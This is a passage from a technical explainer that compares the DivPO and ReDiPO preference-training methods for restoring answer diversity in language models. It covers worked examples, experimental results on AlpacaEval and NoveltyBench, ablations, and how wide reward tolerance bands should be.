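Another version calculates how often each word occurs in the set and averages these frequencies over the words of each answer. The answer with the lowest average counts as the most diverse. For the third version, the researchers gave a much larger model, Llama 3.1-405B, a numbered list of the answers and asked it which was the most unique. They used a similar prompt to find the least unique of the bad answers. They told the model to consider rare words and phrase structure, so even this version partly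 measures wording.

### An example with six answers

When Samuel and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct ten times to name one style of combat sports, it named boxing eight times, karate once and judo once. After standard DPO training, it named boxing all ten times. The six answers below, with invented scores, show how the choice of preference pairs contributes to this loss of variety.

| Answer | Reward | Diversity |
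|---|---|---|
| A: boxing | 9.0 | 0.05 |
| B: boxing, reworded | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| C: judo | 8.6 | 0.40 |
| D: wrestling | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| E: a rambling answer about boxing | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| F: an off-topic answer | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The usual method pairs A with F. Training on that pair keeps the model on topic but also favours the most common answer over the most unusual one. Judo and wrestling have no influence.

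DivPO with $\rho = 0.3$ takes 30% of the 8.0-point range of scores, which is 2.4 points. The top set therefore contains every answer that scores at least 6.6 (A, B, C and D), and the bottom set contains every answer that scores 3.4 or less (E and F). Judo (C) is the most diverse answer in the top set and the rambling boxing answer (E) is the least diverse in the bottom set, so C wins over E. Boxing's 0.4-point lead over judo no longer matters, and F can't win despite having the highest diversity score, because it is in the bottom set.

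A smaller $\rho$ gives a less useful pair. At $\rho = 0.1$ the top set is A, B and C, and the bottom set holds only F. Judo still wins, but against F, which is even more unusual. The rambling answer enters the bottom set only when $\rho$ reaches 0.25.

Even the pair of C and E mixes diversity with quality. The two answers differ by 0.30 in diversity and by 5.6 in reward, and a developer who cared only about quality would have labelled the pair the same way. The model can reduce the DPO loss on this pair just by learning not to ramble. The pair does not compare judo with the good boxing answer, A, so if A becomes less common, that is a side effect, perhaps because A resembles E. Samuel and colleagues later tested DivPO on three models and found no gain in diversity. To separate diversity from quality, they build their own pairs from answers with similar rewards.

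The floor also depends on the batch. If the off-topic answer had scored −15 instead of 1, the range would be 24, the floor would drop to 1.8, and the rambling answer would count as good. The judo answer would still beat it on diversity, but an equally bad answer with stranger content would win.

The opposite problem arises when all the answers are good. If the batch held only A, B, C and D, the range would be 1.5 and the top set would start at 8.55. Wrestling, at 7.5, would be the only answer in the bottom set, so it would be the loser regardless of diversity, and DivPO would train the model to prefer judo to wrestling. A fixed minimum score would avoid the first of these failures, but it would have to be set separately for each prompt because reward scores are not comparable across prompts.

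### Personas, where all valid answers tie

One experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties. They asked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person and give a first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a standard data format. A program gave a reward of 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else. Every valid answer therefore had the same reward, and the choice of $\rho$ did not affect which answers counted as good.

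The starting model's answers varied little, and more than 10% of them used the name Astrid. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, spread the names more evenly but lowered the quality of the answers.

The researchers trained models both offline, on pairs built once, and online, on pairs built from fresh answers as the model changed. They ranked valid personas by how rare their attributes were or how improbable the personas were under the model. To limit the loss of quality during training, they also added pairs with a random valid answer as the winner and a random invalid one as the loser.

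Average diversity, which reflects how many different names, cities and occupations a model produced, was 24.07% for the starting model. Online DPO reduced it to 8.54%, and online DivPO with the frequency measure raised it to 54.14%. The two trained models differ by 45.6 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 45.6% improvement. DivPO's diversity was more than six times DPO's and a little over twice the starting model's.

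Diversity collapsed under DPO even though its pairs gave the model no reason to prefer one valid persona to another. This fits the earlier point that the probabilities of equally good answers can diverge simply because a model samples some of them more often. The collapse was worse online than offline, as one would expect if each round of sampling feeds the next. DivPO did better with online training, where it could treat a name that had become too common as less diverse in the next batch.

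DivPO added rare names and also made the most common names, cities and occupations less dominant. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the method, but the task is unusually favourable because a program can check validity perfectly and "different" only means a different name, city or job.

### Five words for a story

For most creative tasks, no program can decide whether an answer is good. Lanchantin and colleagues next gave the model a story title and asked for five words that could appear in the story. They generated 6,000 titles, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. For each training title, they sampled 100 answers and scored them with ArmoRM, a reward model.

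The short format makes diversity easy to count, since sixteen answers of five words each contain at most 80 different words. The table gives the results with the model's own probabilities as the measure of diversity. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which ArmoRM scored a model's answer above the starting model's.

| Model | Different words, out of 80 | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
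| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | n/a |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.01 | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 40% |

At $\rho = 0.3$, DivPO's answers contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model repeatedly used "witness", "global" and "perspective". The DivPO model used almost twice as many distinct words, spread its use of them more evenly, and had a similar average reward.

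The 6.4% figure understates the loss in quality. A percentage change in reward has no fixed meaning, because reward scores have no natural zero. Gains over the starting model are more informative, and by that measure DivPO kept about 80% of DPO's improvement. The win rate shows a larger loss, from 84% to 68%.

At $\rho = 0.5$, the model's average reward was well above the starting model's, yet it lost 60% of the comparisons. This could happen if a minority of very low scores lowered the starting model's average. The researchers set the reward to zero whenever an answer did not have exactly five words, so part of the apparent gain in quality may come from following that rule more reliably. ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and graded the results, so these figures don't show whether people would like the answers.

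Within those limits, DivPO gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than varying the starting model's sampling temperature or the penalty $\beta$ in DPO. At any given average reward, its answers were at least as diverse as those from either approach. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two much stronger models at the time, scored about as well as DPO on reward but used only 29.9 and 27.2 different words, respectively.

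The choice of diversity measure also mattered. At average rewards of about 0.165, the probability measure gave 54.3 different words, the frequency measure 45.6 and the judge 42.3. The frequency measure and the judge could exceed the starting model's 47.8 only with a higher $\rho$ and a lower reward. The same $\rho$ therefore balances reward and diversity differently depending on how the developer measures diversity.

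The researchers then gave each list of keywords to the untrained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write a one-paragraph story. Keywords from the DivPO model at $\rho = 0.3$ led to stories with 15% more distinct words than keywords from the DPO model. That is far less than 74.6%, though all stories share many ordinary words. The average reward was 0.1600 with DivPO's keywords, 0.1638 with DPO's and 0.1609 with the starting model's. The same model wrote the stories in every case, so this experiment gives little evidence about DivPO as a way to train a storyteller.

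### General instructions on AlpacaEval

For their broadest test, Lanchantin and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled 32 answers to each and trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct for 500 steps, using the probability measure of diversity. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also judges each comparison, so the judge is not the reward model used to build the training data. Because GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects the win rate for length. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. It then sets the difference in length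 to zero and recalculates the win rate. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected scores also ranked models more like human voters did.

The table gives results for every value of $\rho$. Compression here is the compressed size divided by the original size, the inverse of the ratio described earlier, so a higher number means less repetition. Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over a model's answers and is higher when those answers are less predictable. Length is in characters.

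| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Compression | Different words | Entropy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.56% | 25.19% | 0.2497 | 1,393 | 315.7 | 2,643 |
| DPO | 41.30% | 38.83% | 0.1894 | 995 | 127.0 | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 42.68% | 41.99% | 0.2207 | 1,181 | 202.2 | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 44.07% | 39.66% | 0.2247 | 1,178 | 189.0 | 1,835 |
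| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 41.70% | 41.41% | 0.2464 | 1,327 | 242.6 | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 42.29% | 42.50% | 0.2598 | 1,455 | 284.1 | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 31.31% | 32.82% | 0.2949 | 1,910 | 506.4 | 3,878 |

DivPO scored higher than DPO on all three diversity measures at every value of $\rho$. Up to $\rho = 0.3$, it reduced the collapse in diversity but did not bring any measure back to the starting model's level. At $\rho = 0.4$, compression and the number of different words exceeded the starting model's, but entropy was still 10% lower.

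This variety did not lower the win rate until $\rho$ reached 0.5. From 0.1 to 0.4, the win rate stayed slightly above DPO's. The 2.4% improvement over DPO that the paper reports at $\rho = 0.4$ is relative. The absolute difference is about one percentage point, from 41.30% to 42.29%, and the standard errors of the raw win rates are about 1.4 points. The results support the claim that DivPO was no worse than DPO on this test, but not that it was better. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a wider range of good answers during training may itself improve quality, but these differences are too small to show whether it does.

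At $\rho = 0.5$ the length-controlled win rate dropped to 31.31% and the answers became almost twice as long as at $\rho = 0.4$. The raw win rate fell by almost as much, even though the judge tends to favour longer answers, so the length correction did not cause the drop. A threshold of 0.5 lets an answer halfway between the best and the worst count as good, and the least probable of these answers may be improbable because it is flawed.

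The change in length also affects the diversity scores. Longer answers tend to contain more different words, and this form of entropy adds up over the whole answer. DPO's answers were 28% shorter than the starting model's, so some of its apparent loss of diversity comes from length. Shorter answers also partly explain the low entropy at $\rho = 0.4$. Divided by average length, that entropy was about 11% higher than the starting model's.

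The selection rule may have contributed to the long answers. In the keyword task, the researchers added up the log probabilities of an answer's words. If they did the same here, a long answer would usually look more diverse than a short one, because each extra word makes the whole answer less probable. The selection can also favour shorter answers. When Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied DivPO to short stories in *Diverse, not Short*, with entropy as the measure, the chosen answers averaged 50 words fewer than the rejected ones.

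All three measures respond to wording rather than ideas, and the AlpacaEval instructions include many requests for which variety has little value. The results therefore don't show how many more useful options a user would get by asking again.

### How many answers to sample

The effect of a given $\rho$ depends on the number of answers in each batch. Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the instruction experiment with 16, 32 and 64 answers per training prompt and measured the average ArmoRM reward on about 470 other prompts.

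| Model | 16 answers | 32 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1803 | 0.1792 | 0.1791 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.1814 | 0.1801 | 0.1798 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 0.1794 | 0.1780 | 0.1698 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 0.1764 | 0.1776 | 0.1442 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 0.1699 | 0.1620 | 0.1244 |

At $\rho = 0.1$, DivPO was more diverse than DPO and had a slightly higher reward for every batch size. At $\rho = 0.4$, its reward was close to DPO's with batches of 16 or 32 answers but fell sharply with 64. The researchers call the method robust to the number of samples, but this holds only for small values of $\rho$. They also note that high values work better with smaller batches.

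Two features of the method could explain this. A larger batch is more likely to include an extremely bad answer, which widens the range of scores and lowers the reward threshold. It also provides more candidates, so the most unusual answer above the threshold will tend to be stranger. A developer who doubles the batch size may therefore need to reduce $\rho$ to keep the same balance between quality and diversity.

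On these prompts, the answers at $\rho = 0.5$ with 32 samples were 7% longer than DPO's. The doubling in length on AlpacaEval may depend on the type of prompt or on the unit, since the researchers counted characters there and words here. The reward still fell, so extra length cannot fully explain the lower quality.

Small batches often miss rare answers. A sport that the model names 1% of the time will be missing from about 85% of batches of 16 answers and 53% of batches of 64.

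## How does matching answers on reward isolate diversity?

If the two answers in a preference pair have nearly the same reward, the label can reflect something other than quality. Samuel and colleagues use such pairs to favour diversity in their method, ReDiPO (Recovering Distributional Diversity with Preference Optimization). In the combat-sports example, DivPO paired a good judo answer with a rambling one about boxing, and the model could satisfy that preference just by rambling less. ReDiPO pairs the judo answer with a good boxing answer and labels the judo one as preferred.

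ReDiPO also draws on a wider pool of answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, DivPO chose among answers from the model being trained, which seldom produces the kinds of answers that post-training has nearly eliminated. Samuel and colleagues take half of ReDiPO's candidates from the base model, which still produces such answers often.

### From 32 answers to a set of pairs

ReDiPO treats each prompt as follows:

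1. The base model and the instruct model each write 16 answers.
2. The instruct model rewrites every base answer in its own style.
3. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the developer drops the unsafe ones.
4. A reward model scores the rest. An answer stays only if it scores at least $(1-\delta)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean score of the instruct model's answers to that prompt. Samuel and colleagues set $\delta = 0.15$, so the quality floor is 85% of the mean.
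5. If fewer than ten answers remain, or fewer than two that began with the base model, the developer drops the prompt.
6. An embedding model gives each remaining answer its marginal diversity $D$, which is one minus its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour.
7. Two answers can form a pair only if their rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$. The answer with the higher $D$ becomes the chosen one.
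8. The developer ranks the pairs by the difference in $D$ and keeps the top $\alpha$ per cent. No answer may appear in more than 16 pairs.

In symbols, with $R$ for the reward model's score, the condition for a pair and its label are

$$|R(x,r_i)-R(x,r_j)| \le \epsilon, \qquad r^{+} = \arg\max_{r\in\{r_i,r_j\}} D(r), \qquad r^{-} = \arg\min_{r\in\{r_i,r_j\}} D(r)$$

The main experiments use $\epsilon = 6.0$, on the reward model's open-ended scale, and $\alpha = 25$. Samuel and colleagues then trained the instruct model on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. No run took more than about five hours on a single graphics processor.

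The floor in step 4 avoids a weakness of DivPO, whose threshold depends on the worst answer in the batch. One terrible answer from the base model can't lower ReDiPO's floor, and when every answer is good, ReDiPO doesn't have to treat the lowest-scoring one as bad.

Setting the floor as a percentage creates a different problem, because reward scores have no natural zero. If the instruct model's answers average 20, a floor of 85% is 3 points below the average. If they average 4, it is only 0.6 points below. If the average is negative, the floor is above it, so an average answer would fail. For example, 85% of −4 is −3.4.

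### Rewriting the base model's answers

Raw base-model answers make poor training data. Some ignore the request, and others add their own instructions, as several of the monster answers did. Their style is a subtler problem, because an embedding model might rate an answer as unusual for its format, and DPO would then train the instruct model to write like a base model.

Under the rewriting prompt, the instruct model must keep the topic, answer, stance, tone and facts of the base model's draft. It may improve the writing but must not add information that goes much beyond the draft.

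To check that the rewrites kept the original ideas, one of the researchers read 30 rewrites for each of the three models. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, 24 kept the topic fully, 2 partly and 4 not at all. The counts were 21, 7 and 2 for OLMo-3-7B, and 15, 6 and 9 for Qwen3-4B. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of Qwen's failures to base answers that were empty or incoherent, which left nothing to preserve.

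This check used only 30 samples, so the true share of LLaMA rewrites that keep at least part of the topic could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The check is also lenient, because a rewrite could still be about a stone golem but lose whatever made that golem unusual.

The instructions for *ReDiPO*, the code that vsamuel2003 published on GitHub, include a step that removes base answers when the instruct model's answer is clearly better. The paper describes no such step, so anyone repeating the work should also compare the paper with the code.

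### The six combat-sports answers again

Suppose that in the earlier example the instruct model wrote A, B and C, and the base model wrote D, E and F. The rewards of A, B and C (9.0, 8.8 and 8.6) average 8.8, so the floor is 0.85 × 8.8 = 7.48. Wrestling (D) just passes with 7.5. The rambling answer (E) and the off-topic answer (F) fail with 3.0 and 1.0.

Four answers make six possible pairs, though a real run would drop this prompt for having too few answers. The table assumes that removing E and F does not change the diversity scores.

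| Pair | Difference in reward | Difference in diversity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judo (C) and boxing (B) | 0.2 | 0.35 | Judo |
| Judo (C) and boxing (A) | 0.4 | 0.35 | Judo |
| Wrestling (D) and boxing (B) | 1.3 | 0.30 | Wrestling |
| Wrestling (D) and boxing (A) | 1.5 | 0.30 | Wrestling |
| Judo (C) and wrestling (D) | 1.1 | 0.05 | Judo |
| Boxing (A) and boxing (B) | 0.2 | 0.00 | Neither |

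With $\epsilon = 1.5$, all six pairs fall within the tolerance band. In the two pairs with the largest difference in diversity, judo is chosen over boxing, and a developer who keeps the top quarter will train on one or both of them. Training then makes boxing less likely relative to judo.

Without the floor or the band, the off-topic answer would become the chosen answer. Its diversity score is 0.70, so pairing it with either good boxing answer gives a difference of 0.65, the largest in the batch. DPO would then train the model to prefer an off-topic answer to a good one.

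Without the floor, the band would still allow pairs of similarly bad answers. At $\epsilon = 2$, the off-topic answer could be paired with the rambling one and labelled as preferred. The band prevents a barely acceptable answer from being preferred to an excellent one just for being more unusual.

Even with both, the match is only approximate. Judo scores slightly below each boxing answer, so the winner in each of the top two pairs has the lower reward. If unusual answers usually score a little lower than familiar ones, the winners will on average have slightly lower rewards than the losers. The band limits this gap but doesn't remove it.

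### What the quality filter leaves

Samuel and colleagues started with 5,535 training prompts. The table shows what happened to the answers.

| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at the start | 175,648 | 176,352 | 176,376 |
| Removed as unsafe | 2,114 | 3,586 | 1,834 |
| Removed by the quality floor | 102,331 | 95,749 | 84,111 |
| Share of safe answers below the floor | 59% | 55% | 48% |
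| Prompts in the final data | 1,925 | 3,095 | 3,452 |
| Preference pairs | 15,957 | 25,577 | 31,185 |

The safety filter removed about 1% to 2% of the answers. The quality floor removed about half of them or more, and for LLaMA only 35% of the prompts reached the final data.

On average, about 13 of the 32 answers per LLaMA prompt survived the floor. The instruct model wrote 16 of the 32, so the floor must have removed some of its answers as well as base answers, even though the floor is normally below the instruct answers' average.

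This filtering limits the kinds of variety the model can learn. A prompt stays in the data only if at least two base answers, once rewritten, score almost as well as the instruct model's. If the base model has fresh ideas but executes them poorly, the prompt is likely to drop out. A reward model that underrates unfamiliar answers would make this worse by filtering out good ones. The pairs therefore teach variety mainly on prompts where the reward model already scores several kinds of answer highly.

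The remaining data were still enough to change the models. LLaMA had the fewest prompts and pairs, yet it gained more distinct answers than OLMo.

### More distinct answers on NoveltyBench

The main test of diversity used ten answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The prompts cover random choices, facts with several right answers, creative writing and opinions. The table gives the average number of functionally different answers, with 95% confidence intervals where Samuel and colleagues report them.

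| Model | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.78 ± 0.30 | 8.17 ± 0.40 | 8.79 ± 0.30 |
| Instruct | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 5.57 ± 0.58 | 5.16 ± 0.55 |
| Instruct, prompted for unusual answers | 3.75 | 6.34 | 5.21 |
| DPO | 2.56 ± 0.35 | 5.17 ± 0.58 | 3.67 ± 0.50 |
| DivPO | 2.57 ± 0.34 | 5.23 ± 0.53 | 4.97 ± 0.55 |
| ReDiPO | 6.00 ± 0.50 | 7.43 ± 0.47 | 7.42 ± 0.52 |

ReDiPO raised the count by 134% on Qwen, 33% on OLMo and 44% on LLaMA. It closed 55% to 72% of the gap between the instruct and base models. Some of the base model's answers count as different only because they are wrong or off-topic, so closing the whole gap would not be a sensible target.

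The intervals for ReDiPO do not overlap those of the instruct model or of the other two training methods. However, Samuel and colleagues trained each model once, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. They also used marginal diversity on 100 held-out prompts to choose which saved copy of each model to test, excluding copies whose reward or safety had fallen too far. This favours diversity, though the paper says the same rule applied to every experiment.

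Asking for variety achieved much less. The researchers wrote three system prompts, which told the instruct model to avoid typical answers, take less common angles or say something most people would not. Averaged over the three, the gain was 1.19 distinct answers on Qwen, 0.77 on OLMo and 0.05 on LLaMA. An instruction to avoid the obvious answer doesn't specify which other answer to give, so the model may settle on the same "unusual" one each time. All three prompts asked for one unusual answer rather than a list, so other kinds of prompting might work better.

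Longer answers do not explain the improvement. ReDiPO's answers were about a quarter longer than the instruct model's on Qwen and OLMo but almost the same length on LLaMA. On Qwen, ordinary DPO lengthened the answers by nearly as much and added no variety.

The printed examples show a limited gain in diversity. After ReDiPO training, LLaMA's ten answers about combat sports named five sports, up from three for the instruct model. Boxing appeared four times, down from eight, while wrestling and karate appeared twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. Wrestling and Brazilian jiu-jitsu, which the instruct model had not named, replaced boxing in three answers, and karate replaced it in one. Samuel and colleagues write that most of the alternatives to boxing never appeared in the instruct or DivPO answers, but according to their printed lists, this is true only of wrestling.

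For the monster prompt, the researchers count ten distinct creatures out of ten from Qwen after ReDiPO, up from six. The new ones include a stone spider that once guarded a library and a child's pet that turned to stone. The set is more varied than before, but the count overstates how varied it is, because seven of the ten names still contain "Glimmer" or "Gloom" and three of the backstories are about a child called Elara.

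The reliability of the counts depends partly on NoveltyBench's classifier. According to the contribution notes of Zhang and colleagues, one person labelled the classifier's training and evaluation data. The notes also list Samuel as a contributor to the benchmark's code. ReDiPO did not train against the classifier and selected its pairs with a separate embedding model, so the gain is unlikely to come from learning the classifier's mistakes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) applied a newer version of the test to 100 prompts, in which a large language model groups the answers. Running ReDiPO's answers through that version would be a useful check.

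The test prompts are also easy. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes them as intentionally simple, with short answers that leave limited room for variation, so it adds harder data sets. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure variety in style or in long creative writing. They also did not test models larger than 8 billion parameters.

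### Which steps produce the variety

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed or replaced one at a time and retrained OLMo-3-7B.

| Version | Distinct answers out of 10 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, no further training | 5.57 | 0% |
| Pairs chosen at random | 5.76 | 10% |
| No rewriting of base answers | 6.64 | 58% |
| No tolerance band | 7.18 | 87% |
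| No quality filter | 7.21 | 88% |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 100% |

Random pairing produced almost no gain, so extra training on a mixture of instruct answers and rewritten base answers is not enough. The model has to learn from labels that consistently favour the less redundant answer.

Removing the rewriting step also reduced diversity, by 0.79 distinct answers, though the model still gave over one more than the instruct model. Samuel and colleagues suggest that rewriting makes the base model's answers more usable as candidates. For example, more of them may pass the quality floor, or the pairs may differ more in content and less in style. The researchers did not report a run using only instruct answers, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain depends on using a base model.

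Removing the band lowered the count by 0.25, and removing the quality filter lowered it by 0.22. Both differences are well within the test's uncertainty for this model, which is about half an answer either way. The diversity therefore doesn't come from matching on reward. Matching is meant to keep training on the diversity labels from making the model's answers worse, and Samuel and colleagues found that helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat without it.

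The small effect does not mean that the band was idle. Each prompt in the final data had at least ten answers, which make 45 possible pairs, and a quarter of 45 is about 11. The OLMo data contained only about 8 pairs per prompt. The limit of 16 pairs per answer can't account for the shortfall, so even at $\epsilon = 6.0$ the band must have excluded a fair number of pairs. (Much narrower bands did reduce the number of distinct answers.)

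The quality filter's small effect is also some evidence that it discards few useful ideas. If it had been removing many, OLMo should have become more varied without it, but it did not. The test was not repeated on LLaMA, which lost more of its data to the filter.

No run removed both the filter and the band. The off-topic answer in the combat-sports example can win only when both are absent, so the ablations don't show how often that failure would occur in practice.

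### Why DivPO gained nothing here

DivPO changed the number of distinct answers by 0% on Qwen, −6% on OLMo and −4% on LLaMA compared with the instruct models. Lanchantin and colleagues had reported gains of 46% for general instructions and 75% for story keywords, but the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. Lanchantin and colleagues measured those gains against a model trained with DPO, which had already lost diversity. Samuel and colleagues use the starting model as the baseline. Against that baseline, the same DivPO models produced only 4% more distinct words on general instructions and 14% more on story keywords.

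On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model that Lanchantin and colleagues used, Samuel and colleagues found 3.67 distinct answers after DPO and 4.97 after DivPO, which is 35% more. Both groups therefore found that DivPO keeps much of the diversity that DPO loses on this model. On Qwen and OLMo, DPO reduced diversity little or not at all, so there was little loss for DivPO to prevent.

The measures of diversity also differ. Those of Lanchantin and colleagues respond to wording, while NoveltyBench counts functionally different answers. The printed combat-sports answers show that these measures can give very different results. The ten answers from the LLaMA instruct model contain 9 different words and the ten from the DivPO model contain 29, but each set names three sports. Most of the additional words come from one DivPO answer that explains what judo is. Across NoveltyBench, the DivPO version of LLaMA wrote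 answers 39% longer than the instruct model's, which gave it more room to vary its wording without offering new ideas.

Finally, the two teams used slightly different methods. Lanchantin and colleagues made one pair per prompt from 10,000 real user requests. Samuel and colleagues used their own smaller set of prompts and kept the DivPO pairs with the most improbable answers per token, up to a fixed total, which could fill the training data with oddly worded answers. Their description of the baseline also gives no value for $\rho$, which controls DivPO's balance between reward and diversity. They trained with LoRA and, for Qwen and OLMo, with a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model ($\beta = 0.03$, compared with 0.1).

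Neither paper separates these explanations. Testing the original DivPO models on NoveltyBench would show how much depends on the measure, and running DivPO with the original settings on Samuel and colleagues' prompts would show how much depends on the implementation.

One of DivPO's experiments supports matching on reward. In the persona task, Lanchantin and colleagues drew both the more diverse winner and the less diverse loser from the valid answers, which all receive the same reward, so those pairs matched exactly. DivPO made by far its largest gain over the starting model on this task, but the task was also unusually simple, so matching may not explain all of the gain.

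## How wide should the tolerance be?

ReDiPO treats two answers as equally good when their reward scores differ by no more than 6.0 points. Whether that is a small difference depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores. Samuel and colleagues say they set this tolerance, $\epsilon$, relative to the spread of scores on the instruct model's answers, but their definition doesn't give a figure for that spread.

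### Four units of tolerance

Developers have measured reward tolerances in at least four units. The table shows how three changes in the scores for a prompt affect each one. The first two changes do not alter the ranking of the answers.

| Unit | Example | Add 10 to every score | Double every score | Include one terrible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the range | ρ in DivPO | No effect | No effect | Lowers the threshold sharply |
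| Share of the mean | δ in ReDiPO's quality floor | Changes which answers pass | No effect | Little effect |
| Fixed gap | ε in ReDiPO's band | No effect | Halves the effective width | No effect |
| Standard deviations | Positions used by Xiao and colleagues | No effect | No effect | Widens the unit, less so in large batches |

Setting the floor as a share of the mean has the most basic flaw because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning on its own. In the combat-sports example, the instruct model's answers averaged 8.8, the floor was 7.48, and four answers passed. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves all preferences between answers unchanged, but the average becomes −1.2 and the floor −1.02, so only the first boxing answer, now at −1.0, still passes. A floor set a fixed number of points below the mean would avoid this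 problem.

In a large batch, a single outlier changes the standard deviation, the unit Xiao and colleagues used, less than it changes the range. Suppose 200 answers have a standard deviation of 3. Adding one answer 20 points below the mean raises the standard deviation to about 3.3, but increases the range from roughly 16 points to 28. This advantage mostly disappears in small batches. If the off-topic answer in the six-answer example had scored −15 instead of 1, the standard deviation would have risen from 3.1 to 8.6.

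The range and the standard deviation both depend on the batch, not on how large a difference people notice. One standard deviation may be too small for any reader to detect if all the answers to a prompt are excellent, but may separate a good answer from a mediocre one if half of them are nonsense.

A fixed gap avoids this problem, but it does not carry over from one reward model to another. Rescaling the scores can help. *PoEM* (2026) standardises the scores of several reward models, including the one in ReDiPO, before averaging them. A developer who rescaled once across the whole data set, rather than separately for each prompt, could use the same gap with different reward models.

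### What a gap of 6 means

A fixed gap also converts into a preference probability under the Bradley-Terry rule. The higher-scoring answer is preferred 95% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99.8% of the time at a gap of 6. To ensure that no more than 60% of people would prefer either answer in a pair, a developer would need $\epsilon = \log 1.5$, or about 0.4.

Pairs at the edge of the band are the worst case, and most pairs have smaller gaps. But if the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 6, the higher-scoring answer would still win 88% of the time on average.

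This reading assumes that the reward model's probabilities match people's choices. ReDiPO uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report training it on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss, so the conversion is at least right in principle.

Their data selection is a reason to expect exaggerated gaps. In the large-scale stage, they kept pairs whose original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data and with either language-model judges or their best current reward model. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, raw labels would split 60/40 and the best-fitting gap would be 0.4. If a filter removes most of the minority labels, the remaining data look nearly unanimous and the best-fitting gap is much larger. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable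 Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities drifting towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

The model's accuracy supports the same conclusion. It scores 77.3% on PPE Preference, a test of agreement with real human preferences. A reward model is calibrated if answers it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time. A calibrated model that is right on 77% of pairs would have an average confidence of 77%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.2. If this model's gaps are usually several points, it is overconfident.

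In an example on Skywork's model card, the correct answer to a word problem about sharing apples scores 23.0 and a wrong one scores 3.59. Taken literally as log-odds, that 19.41-point gap means odds of about 270 million to 1. A tolerance of $\epsilon = 6$ is less than a third of the gap, which makes it look more moderate. But a right and a wrong answer to a sum differ much more in quality than two acceptable stories do, and one example cannot show how scores spread on open-ended prompts.

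Accuracy gives only indirect evidence about calibration. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) compared reward models' probabilities with results on RewardBench 2, a test in which the model picks the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models were usually also more accurate, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They left out the benchmark's category of equally good answers because it did not fit the best-of-four format.

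A tolerance of $\epsilon = 6$ is better understood as a limit on large differences than as a standard of equal quality. When two responses differ by 6 in reward, the reward model gives the higher-scoring one a 99.8% chance of being preferred. People may be much less certain about such pairs, but only human comparisons could show how much less.

The quality floor already excludes some of the pairs that the band would exclude. If the instruct answers average 20, the floor is 17, and the band can exclude a pair only when its better answer scores above 23. When Samuel and colleagues chose which saved copy of each model to test, they also allowed average reward to drop by 6 points, which is a large loss by the Bradley-Terry rule.

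### The sweep over ε and α

Samuel and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B with nine combinations of $\epsilon$, the width of the band, and $\alpha$, the share of pairs kept.

| ε | Distinct answers, α = 10% | α = 25% | α = 50% | MTBench, α = 10% | α = 25% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 7.138 | 7.125 | 7.081 |
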